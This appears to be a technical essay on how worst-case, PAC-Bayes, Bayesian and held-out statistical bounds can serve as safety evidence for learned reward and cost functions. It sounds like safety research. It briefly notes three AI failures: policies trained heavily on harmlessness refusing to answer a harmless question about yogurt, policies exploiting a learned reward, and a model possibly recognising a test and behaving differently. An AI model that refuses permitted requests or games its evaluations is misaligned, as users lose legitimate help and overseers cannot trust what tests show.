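# Statistical guarantees for learned objectives: worst-case, PAC-Bayes and Bayesian bounds as safety evidence

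## What a learned objective is and what a guarantee could say about it

A learned objective is a reward or cost function that a computer infers from human demonstrations, comparisons or labels, and that developers then train an AI system to optimize. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or answer, with higher numbers for better ones, while a cost function assigns lower numbers to better ones. Developers use learning when they cannot write the function by hand. For example, nobody has a formula for a considerate lane change or a helpful answer, but many people can demonstrate considerate driving, and most can say which of two answers they prefer.

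The true reward is the function that people have in mind, and nobody observes it directly. Someone who wants to rely on the system therefore has to show, from limited data, that the inferred function is close enough to the true one. There are several statistical methods for doing this, and each produces a certificate, which is a numerical bound together with the assumptions under which it holds. Two certificates with the same numerical bound can be bounding quite different quantities.

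### From demonstrations and comparisons to a policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from an expert's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learns from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. The learner is given the possible states of the world, the available actions, where each action tends to lead, and a record of the demonstrator's states and actions, but not the reward function.

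The record can't identify a single reward function, because infinitely many make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state and setting the total size of the weights to one. This also excludes the all-zero reward, but infinitely many candidates can remain. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a weighted collection of them instead of choosing one.

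For language models the usual raw material is comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and marks the better one. The standard account of how such marks come about is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the true reward, the model gives the probability that the person prefers y as

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

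If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Developers then fit a neural network, the reward model, by adjusting it until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so developers cannot tell from the data whether all answers to a prompt should score ten points higher.

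The Bradley–Terry formula also builds noise into the labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human judge, so the "true" reward was known. When they drew 300,000 labels from the formula, 33.6% contradicted the judge's ranking. A learner that had recovered the judge's reward perfectly would still have mispredicted about a third of those labels.

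In the last stage, developers train a policy on the learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual target as the average learned reward minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Developers include the penalty because earlier researchers found that optimizing the learned reward alone made answers worse.

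### Four quantities a certificate might bound

There are at least four places along this chain where someone could attach a bound.

- (a) Comparison error: the probability that the learned objective picks the wrong winner in a new pair that a person has judged. With demonstrations, the counterpart is the error in predicting what the expert does next.
- (b) The learned score: the average of the learned objective over the policy's own behaviour.
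- (c) Policy loss: the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy under study, both measured by the true reward.
- (d) The probability of harm in use.

All four are called safety or quality in the literature. Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, which is one minus (a). The certificate of Chittepu and colleagues limits the average of a learned cost function, so it concerns (b). Brown and Niekum bound (c) and would have the hospital robot ask for more demonstrations whenever that bound is too high. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrow form of (d): the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, where a classifier or a human moderator decides what counts as harmful.

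A bound on (a) does not bound (b), because (a) concerns only rankings. Multiplying every learned reward by ten leaves the comparison error unchanged but increases the learned score tenfold. The size of the gaps between rewards also matters for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training must be slow if a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers a policy is likely to give. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. They also show, for a simplified class of policies, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than one that is wrong about nearly every pair.

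An accuracy figure also applies only to the set of pairs on which it was measured, and a policy in training produces its own answers, which may look nothing like the ones in that set. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, provides some evidence of how much this matters. In the training runs it describes, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality. When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even top scorers often failed to improve the policy.

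The step from (b) to (c) is the dangerous one, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, and the learned objective ranks 99 of them exactly as the true reward does but puts the worst answer first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, a comparison error of 2%. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer then has the best possible learned score and the worst possible policy loss. With 10,000 answers and the same flaw, the comparison error falls to 0.02%, but the policy still gives the worst answer. The divergence penalty can prevent this. If the original model gave all 100 answers equally often, moving entirely to one of them produces a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, and with a large enough β the penalty outweighs the gain in learned score. How large β must be depends on how badly the learned objective errs, which nobody knows.

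Trained systems show milder versions of the same flaw. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies, trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness, that refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded the refusal, while a second reward model, not used in training, penalised it. A certificate on the first model's score would have been correct, but it would have counted the refusals as successes.

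Errors in the learned objective do not always matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward equal to the true reward plus a constant is numerically wrong everywhere but ranks every answer correctly, so selecting answers by it does no harm. Errors matter when they lie where optimisation pushes the policy. We cannot tell from the comparison error or the learned score whether they do.

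Policy loss comes closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is an average. Suppose a good lift by the hospital robot earns 1, a dropped patient earns 0, and the best policy never drops anyone. A policy loss of 0.01 is then compatible with one dropped patient in every hundred lifts. More generally, if every harmful outcome earns at least h less than the best achievable outcome, the probability of harm is at most the policy loss divided by h. However, someone has to justify the value of h, and the bound fails if the true reward omits a harm. This can happen because the true reward is defined by what the people who supplied the data want, and they may not have considered bystanders. A large policy loss also does not imply harm, since a robot that refuses to lift anyone has a very large policy loss but drops nobody.

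### Safety cases

A certificate alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy a system. In other industries that decision often rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) says a safety case combines a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. It also says nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most capable AI systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still treats such cases as an "aspirational north star", though the company wants structured safety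 documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

A statistical certificate is evidence in a safety case, and an argument has to connect the quantity it bounds to the safety claim. This connection is a weak point in practice. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to a published framework that supports a claim of no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. They also complain that AI developers tend to argue from tests on the finished system, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. On that view, even an excellent certificate is a small part of the case, and judging how much confidence the whole case deserves is a further problem.

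### Three limits from 300 clean tests

The main kinds of bound are easiest to compare on the simplest evidence. Suppose an auditor runs 300 pass-or-fail tests on a policy, and it passes all of them. Suppose also that the tests are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. How high could the failure rate p still be?

The exact answer starts from the chance of a clean record. If the failure rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)^300. It shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is 0.99%. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. So 0.99% is the 95% upper confidence limit. The remaining 5% is the failure probability, written δ: the chance, over the random draw of the tests, that the stated bound is false. (Nazeri and colleagues split δ between an upper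 and a lower limit, and with that convention the upper one here would be 1.22%.)

The guarantee is that the procedure, repeated on fresh data, gives a true bound at least 95% of the time, whatever the real failure rate. This frequency is called the procedure's coverage. The guarantee does not imply a 95% probability that this particular policy fails less than 0.99% of the time. To make that kind of statement, the auditor needs a prior, which is a set of weights over the possible failure rates from before the tests. Updating the prior with the test data gives the posterior, which is the set of weights after the tests.

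A uniform prior treats every rate p from 0 to 100% alike, so the posterior weight on each rate is proportional to (1 − p)^300. Ninety-five per cent of that weight lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/301), so the 95% credible limit is again 0.99%. To one more digit, the confidence limit is 0.994% and the credible limit is 0.990%. The formulas differ only in that the credible limit uses 301 instead of 300, as if the uniform prior had added one passed test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the exact confidence interval matches the Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed.

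The two limits agree because the prior is uniform, and they differ under other priors. An auditor who thinks high failure rates are more likely, and weights each failure rate p in proportion to p, gets a credible limit of 1.56% from the same 300 passes. An auditor whose prior is equivalent to 100 earlier clean tests gets 0.74%. The confidence limit is 0.99% for both. Although the credible limit depends on a prior, it addresses the question people usually mean to ask, which is how probable a low failure rate is, given the test results.

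The third limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known concentration bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to lie from its true mean. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) states that, for n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 300 gives ε = √(ln 20 / 600), or 7.1%. Since the observed failure rate was zero, the upper limit on the true rate is also 7.1%, about seven times the exact limit.

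Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold however much scores between 0 and 1 vary, including the extreme case where half are 0 and half are 1. A system that rarely fails produces scores that vary very little, but the inequality doesn't use this fact. At a true failure rate of 7.1%, the chance of 300 clean tests is about 3 in 10 billion, while Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that it is below 5%. With n clean tests, the exact limit shrinks roughly as 3/n, but Hoeffding's shrinks as 1/√n, so lowering it to 0.99% would take about 15,000 clean tests. The inequality is more general, however, because it also works for graded scores, such as a harm rating of 0.3, and the scores need not share a distribution.

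With little data, Hoeffding's limit can be too loose to be informative. After one clean test it is 122%, which is a vacuous bound, meaning one no better than the limit known before any data. The exact limit is 95%, which is technically informative but too high to be useful. Lower limits can be vacuous too. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model's answers to a prompt, found no harmful ones, and got a lower limit of zero on the probability of harm.

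The textbook error bar does worse than any of these. Its width depends on the observed scatter, and 300 identical passes have none, so it gives a failure rate of zero, plus or minus zero. Bowyer and colleagues measured the coverage of such intervals on simulated test results. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. Simple Bayesian intervals did well in the same simulation, but the setup favored them because the true success rates were drawn from the prior they assumed.

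All three limits on the 300 tests assume independence, and this matters more than the choice among them. Suppose the auditor had written thirty versions of each of ten scenarios, and that all versions of a scenario pass or fail together. The evidence then amounts to ten tests, and the exact limit rises from 0.99% to 26%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The auditor already knows the result on the fixed list of 300, so the 0.99% limit concerns the wider population. It bounds the probability of harm in use, quantity (d), only if real use resembles that population and the scorer catches every harm. If the scorer is itself a learned cost function, the 300 passes are evidence about how the policy performs under the learned objective, which is quantity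 (b).

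## Worst-case bounds on a reward inferred from demonstrations

When a robot learns from demonstrations, nobody has written down the reward, so a test has no standard for telling a pass from a failure. Worst-case bounds address this by covering every reward function, within a stated class, that the demonstrator could have had in mind. If the robot does nearly as well as the demonstrator under all of them, it does nearly as well under the true one, whichever that is. Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee of this kind in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and later researchers tightened it.

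### Matching feature counts

The argument requires the reward of a state to be a weighted sum of k features, each between 0 and 1, that the designer chooses in advance. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 during a collision. The designer doesn't know the weights, except that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1.

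Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy π is a weighted sum too:

value of π = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π).

Here w₁ to w_k are the unknown weights, and μ₁(π) is the discounted count of the first feature, which is the average total of that feature over a run of the policy π, with later steps counting less. The counts don't depend on the weights, so a designer with a simulator can compute them without knowing the reward.

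The difference in value between a learned policy and the demonstrator is the sum, over all features, of the feature's weight times the gap between their two counts. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, this sum can't exceed the largest gap. So if all the counts agree to within ε, the two values agree to within ε, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng reached this conclusion using the Euclidean distance between the two lists of counts. Brown and Niekum use the largest gap instead, which is never greater than the Euclidean distance and so gives a tighter bound.

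In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes, avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane. The car spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and 13.25% in the left lane. Under the policy the algorithm learned, it spent 60.4% and 9.04%. The left-lane difference of 4.2 percentage points is the largest among the six features that Abbeel and Ng list for this test. Under any reward built from those six features, the learned policy and the recorded drive therefore differ by at most 0.042 per step.

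The algorithm finds such a policy by alternating two steps. It first finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Then it trains the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Once no choice of weights gives the demonstrator a margin above ε, some random mixture of the policies on the list has counts within ε of the demonstrator's. The weights that the algorithm tries need not resemble the true ones.

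### From recorded counts to true counts

The demonstrator's true counts are averages over infinitely many runs, but the designer has only m recordings. A careful driver may happen to use the left lane more than usual in a two-minute recording. A discounted count lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a scaled count between 0 and 1. If the m demonstrations are independent, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the average scaled count for one feature differs from its true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2mτ²).

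All k averages have to be accurate at once. The usual tool for this is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. For k features that sum is 2k × exp(−2mτ²). Setting it equal to δ, solving for τ and undoing the scaling gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

largest error in any count ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2k/δ) / (2m)).

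The designer can compute a certificate for a particular policy by adding this error to the largest gap between the policy's counts and the recorded ones. The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so adding features increases the error only slightly.

Abbeel and Ng's own theorem is more demanding because it goes through the Euclidean distance. If each of k counts is off by the same amount, the Euclidean distance is √k times that amount, so each count has to be more accurate. To guarantee a value within ε of the demonstrator's, they need

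m ≥ 2k × ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the factor of k. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the demonstrator. If the computations along the way are exact, their theorem needs

m ≥ 18 × ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

This is an improvement when there are more than nine features. With fewer, Abbeel and Ng's version is slightly better.

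### When the bound stops being vacuous

Brown and Niekum tried Syed and Schapire's bound on 200 randomly generated grid worlds. Each is a board of 9 by 9 squares with eight kinds of terrain, one feature for each kind, and the learner has to infer from demonstrations how costly each terrain is. Moves go sideways 30% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. Brown and Niekum solved the theorem for ε, which gives the policy loss that it can certify from a given number of demonstrations:

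policy loss ≤ (3/(1 − γ)) × √(2 ln(2k/δ) / m).

They report limits of 142.59 after one demonstration, 63.77 after five and 47.53 after nine, all at 95% confidence.

With a discount factor of 0.9, successive steps have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. Every discounted count therefore lies between 0 and 10, so neither the gap between two counts nor the policy loss can exceed 10, whatever the data. A limit of 142.59 is 14 times the largest possible loss. Brown and Niekum found that the bound held in all 200 worlds, but any limit above 10 would also have held.

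The bound shrinks with the square root of m, so it takes 204 demonstrations to bring it from 142.59 to just under 10, where it first becomes informative. Even then it rules out only policies that are about as bad as possible. A limit of 5, half the maximum, takes about 814 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that a limit of 0.94 takes 23,146, whereas their Bayesian bound averaged 0.94 on the same worlds after one demonstration.

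But the published limits don't quite follow from the published formula. With eight features and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 101.9 after one demonstration, while the table gives 142.59. Replacing δ with 0.95 and the 2 under the square root with 8 gives exactly 142.59, so the table probably contains an error. The formula as printed becomes informative after 104 demonstrations and reaches 0.94 after about 11,800, which is half the published number but still far more than anyone would collect for a toy problem.

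Whether a bound is informative does not depend on the discount factor, which scales the bound and the largest possible loss equally, so the theorems are easy to compare across experiments. The table shows how many demonstrations each theorem needs, at 95% confidence, before it excludes anything. The last column uses the largest error in any count directly and assumes that the policy matches the recorded counts exactly.

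| Experiment | Features | Abbeel and Ng's theorem | Syed and Schapire's theorem | Largest error in any count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum's grid worlds | 8 | 93 | 104 | 3 |
| Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator | 15 | 192 | 116 | 4 |
| Abbeel and Ng's grid worlds | 64 | 1,005 | 142 | 4 |

Much of the looseness comes from the proofs, not from the worst-case approach. On Brown and Niekum's grids, the direct calculation bounds the loss by 17.0/√m for m demonstrations. This bound is vacuous for one or two demonstrations, but falls to 7.6 after five and 0.94 after about 330. The theorems are looser because they must hold for whatever policy the algorithm returns, so they allow separately for sampling error and imperfect matching. An auditor who has the finished policy can measure the mismatch instead of allowing for it in advance.

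The algorithms also did much better in practice than any of these bounds suggest. Each of Abbeel and Ng's driving policies came from one demonstration, and on their 64-feature grids a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. These results are evidence that the method works on those problems, but they are not a certificate, because the experimenters could only measure performance on the grids with a true reward they had written themselves.

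### What the worst case buys

None of these calculations used a prior. The bound holds for every set of weights in the class, so even an auditor who distrusts the designer's opinions about which rewards are likely does not need to examine them.

A feature-matching bound also holds when many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards are compatible with a given expert. In one of their examples, the expert prefers the second of two actions, but a safety rule allows it at most three-quarters of the time, so the expert uses it exactly that often. Raising the action's reward further would not change the expert's behaviour, so no number of demonstrations could show how strongly the expert prefers it. The bound still holds because it covers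 both a moderate and an extreme reward for that action.

That immunity, however, covers only the policy, and only in the environment where the expert demonstrated. Developers often want to use the learned reward to train a new policy in a different environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, under some technical conditions, that the learned reward must equal the true one up to a constant for this to be safe under all small changes in how actions lead to outcomes and all settings of the safety limits. This is because two rewards can differ by bonuses and penalties that cancel out under one set of dynamics but not under another. A certificate for a hospital robot's lifting policy in one ward would therefore be little evidence about a policy trained on the same learned reward for a ward with different beds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a sampling theorem similar to Syed and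 Schapire's that covers safety constraints as well. For features between 0 and 1, its constant is 32 rather than the 18 in Syed and Schapire's theorem, so it requires more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

Covering every reward has a cost that is easiest to see when someone has to choose between policies. In Brown and Niekum's driving simulator, a single demonstration showed a car that changed lanes at random and never hit anything. They then computed the largest gap in counts for three policies. A policy that avoided collisions and kept to the right lane scored 5.51. One that ignored other cars, and averaged 13.65 collisions, scored 1.93. One that tried to hit other cars, and averaged 42.75 collisions, scored 4.11. The safest policy had the worst score because it used the lanes differently from the demonstrator, and lane features are active much more often than the collision feature.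 The worst-case weights put everything on the single feature with the largest gap, which here amounts to a reward for staying out of the right lane and nothing else. Under that reward the safe policy really would be the worst of the three. The demonstration makes such a reward unlikely, because a driver with that aim would not have changed lanes at random, but the calculation takes no account of how likely a reward is. (These scores also leave out the sampling error. For one demonstration and six features it is 16.6, which makes all three bounds vacuous.)

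### What the worst case still assumes

These guarantees cover only rewards built from the chosen features. Syed and Schapire show that if even the closest such reward differs from the true one by up to ε_R in some state, the bound grows by 2ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 20ε_R on the grid worlds. An unmodelled reward of 0.05 per step adds 1 to the certified loss, however many demonstrations there are, and one of 0.5 makes the bound vacuous. Nobody can measure ε_R, because that would require knowing the true reward. If the designer of the hospital robot includes no feature for the patient's pain, the robot can match every recorded count and still hurt people. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every combination of state and action would remove the problem, but anything larger than a toy problem would then need an enormous number of features. The demonstrations would also have to cover all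 the situations that matter, which is a greater difficulty than the logarithmic term in the sampling bound.

The guarantees also compare the policy with the demonstrator, whereas policy loss compares it with the best possible policy. If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, the shortfall must be added to the bound, and its size can't be determined from the recordings. Abbeel and Ng also demonstrated a driving style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstration was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%, so the imitation was quite successful. A feature-matching certificate would apply to this policy just as it would to the careful one.

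Syed and Schapire's algorithm can do better than a bad demonstrator if the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. In their driving simulator, one expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced both figures exactly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, which was given the information that collisions and leaving the road are bad, produced a policy that did neither. This information acts as a prior, though a modest one that an auditor could easily check. If the designer doesn't know which features are good and which are bad, they have to include each feature twice, once as it is and once negated, and the advantage over the demonstrator disappears. On the eight-feature grids, the extra features raise the number of demonstrations needed only from 104 to 118.

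### Why uniform bounds grow with the size of a reward model

Everything above depends on the reward being linear. Once the k feature counts are accurate, the value is accurate for every choice of weights, so the union bound has to cover only k averages. Most modern reward models are neural networks that learn their own features from comparisons, and no short list of averages determines the value under all of them. Most of the available bounds for these models limit the error on new comparisons, or a closely related loss. Some papers also bound how far the resulting policy falls short of a benchmark policy, and those bounds depend on the complexity of the network class too.

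Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network fixed before looking at the data. Training chooses a network because it fits the data, so its error on those data tends to understate its true error. A uniform bound corrects for this by covering every network that training could have chosen. For M such networks and n comparisons, the union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true error is at most √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) for all of them.

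A neural network with p weights, stored at 16 bits each, has M = 2^(16p) possible settings, so ln M is about 11p. The limit on the gap therefore drops below 100% only when n exceeds about 5.5p, or about 39 billion comparisons for a reward model with 7 billion weights. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version for continuous weights, which applies Hoeffding's inequality at every point of a grid over the weights. A grid with ten points per weight has 10^p points, so the logarithm is again proportional to p.

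More refined methods avoid counting networks one by one. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) states the classical theorem with its constants. For scores of −1 and 1 and a class of VC dimension V, the chance that any member's average on n examples is off by more than ε is at most

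8 × (en/V)^V × exp(−nε²/32).

In the most favourable case, a reward model makes no mistakes on its training comparisons. Even then, for large V, the theorem guarantees a true error below 100% only after about 37 comparisons per unit of V. Guaranteeing an error below 50%, the rate of a coin flip, takes about 200 per unit. For the usual kinds of network, V is at least of the order of the number of weights.

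Rademacher complexity depends on the actual data. Each example is assigned +1 or −1 by coin flip, and the complexity measures how closely the best function in the class can match the flips, averaged over many rounds of flipping. If a class can match any sequence of flips, a function's good performance on the training data is no evidence that it will perform well on new data. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for reward models that learn from comparisons of simulated robot movements. Its theorem bounds the expected loss on new comparisons by the sum of four terms: the training loss, an allowance for wrong labels, four times the Rademacher complexity, and 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

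For their experiments, which start from 100 labelled comparisons, we calculate that the last of these terms is 0.41 at 95% confidence. The loss is logarithmic, and a model that always answers "50–50" scores 0.69 on it, so the other three terms must total less than 0.28 for the bound to beat that model. Liu and colleagues' algorithm adds comparisons that it generates and labels itself, which shrinks the last term but introduces wrong labels. They use the theorem to explain which factors affect accuracy, and they don't give a value for the complexity term. Their networks have three layers with 256 units, which on the usual reading means at least 65,000 weights, and we would be surprised if such networks couldn't fit random labels on 100 comparisons.

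*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the gap between training loss and true loss that depends on the size of the network. Leaving out logarithms and some other factors, the limit grows as √(Dp/n), where D is the number of layers, p the number of weights and n the number of comparisons. For a network with 7 billion weights in 32 layers and a million comparisons, this factor alone is about 470, while guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The full limit also contains a constant that the theorem says exists but doesn't specify, so nobody could compute a certificate from it even for a small network. The same is true of the paper's main result, which limits the policy loss of a policy that always picks the answer with the highest learned reward.

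Other recent theorems have a similar gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the error of a Bradley–Terry reward model in terms of a Rademacher complexity, but gives no value for that complexity. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a measure related to the VC dimension for a collection of reward functions, and its bound grows with both the complexity of each function and the number of functions. These results describe how fast the error falls as data accumulate. An auditor who needs a numerical bound for one trained network would still have to find a value for the complexity of its function class.

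*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proves a Rademacher bound that does not depend on the number of weights. It applies to rewards that are linear in given features, with a cap on the overall length of the weight vector, and the complexity depends on that cap and the size of the features. Developers could apply this to a reward model by freezing a language model and training only a final linear layer. But they would then be assuming, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the right features were there from the start.

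A more direct calculation fixed the bound for feature matching, but better proofs can't do the same for uniform bounds on full networks. A uniform bound must hold for every network in the class, and a large enough class contains a network that has memorised the training comparisons and gets nearly everything else wrong. The gap between that network's training error and its true error is close to 100%, so the bound must allow for a gap of that size, even if training would never produce such a network.

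Better bounds therefore have to depend on the particular network that training produced. PAC-Bayes bounds are looser when that network is less probable under a prior, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents them as a way to avoid measures that scale with the number of parameters. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that on simple decision problems PAC-Bayes bounds can be substantially tighter than uniform bounds when the good policies lie close together. A simpler remedy is to test the finished network on comparisons not used in its training, because M is then 1 and the bound no longer depends on the network's size.

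## Bounds from a held-out safety test

A test on held-out data gives a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size, if developers use the data only after training has ended. With 4,000 held-out comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true error at 1.7 percentage points above the measured error, with 90% confidence.

The developers can't train on the held-out data, and the guarantee covers only a single use of that data. The guarantee also assumes that the model doesn't recognise the test and behave differently in it.

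### The Seldonian scheme

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), made a probabilistic guarantee part of the definition of an acceptable learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that zero or less is acceptable, and a failure probability δ. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns from data D, the algorithm is Seldonian when

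Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such an algorithm usually splits the data in two. It uses the first part to train a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test. It uses the second part to compute an upper confidence limit on g for that candidate. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

This last option is necessary because there may be too little data for any algorithm to meet the constraint. The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier preprint on the framework, points out that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" counts as Seldonian.

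The guarantee also counts "no solution found" as a safe outcome, which depends on what the developer falls back on. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example with AI agents that revise their own programs. In 25 of 432 cases, neither the current program nor its two proposed revisions passed all the tests. Keeping the current program meant keeping an unsafe one in 14 of the 25 cases and an otherwise incorrect one in the other 11. Going back to the original program gave a correct one every time. (The 14 unsafe cases come from only three lines of descent, so they are not independent.)

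Thomas and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the policy decides how much insulin to inject before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

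The failure probability δ limits the share of all runs that return an unsafe model, not the share of returned models that are unsafe. Suppose δ is 10% and 1,000 runs produce 900 slightly unsafe candidates and 100 safe ones. If 90 of the unsafe candidates and all of the safe ones pass the test, the algorithm returns an unsafe model in 9% of runs, which is within the guarantee. But 90 of the 190 returned models, or 47%, are unsafe. An auditor who sees only the returned models should therefore ask how many candidates failed the test.

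### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues apply this scheme to language models. They start with two sets of human judgements on pairs of answers, one recording which answer is more helpful and the other which is more harmful. They fit a reward model to the first set and a cost model to the second, both with the Bradley–Terry formula, and divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.

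They then train the policy to maximise the learned reward, minus the usual divergence penalty, subject to

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest average cost they will accept. Safe RLHF, the 2023 method they build on, constrains only the average cost. They add the second term because training checks the constraint many times on the same data, and some policies will look safe by luck. The term also leaves room for the confidence limit in the final test. For a batch of 64 answers and a safety set of 4,000 prompts, their formula gives K = 0.69 at δ = 0.1.

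In the final test, the policy answers each of the m prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers. If s is the standard deviation of these scores, the upper limit on the expected cost is

average cost + t × s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and large m. With 4,000 prompts the added margin is only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that really met the training constraint should pass easily. If the limit is at most τ, the algorithm returns the policy. (As printed, the algorithm compares the limit with zero instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is zero, but with a negative τ it would let through policies that miss the threshold. It is probably a slip.)

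Their theorem states that the probability of the algorithm returning a policy with expected cost above τ is at most δ. Such a policy passes the test only if its computed upper confidence limit is at or below τ, which means its expected cost is above that limit. This happens with probability at most δ. The proof doesn't depend on how the developers trained the policy, so the same test would give the same guarantee for a policy from ordinary Safe RLHF. The pessimistic constraint only makes the policy more likely to pass.

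### What each limit assumes

The theorem's guarantee depends on the upper limit being valid, and the t limit is exact only if the average cost follows a normal distribution. Chittepu and colleagues argue that normality is a reasonable approximation for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

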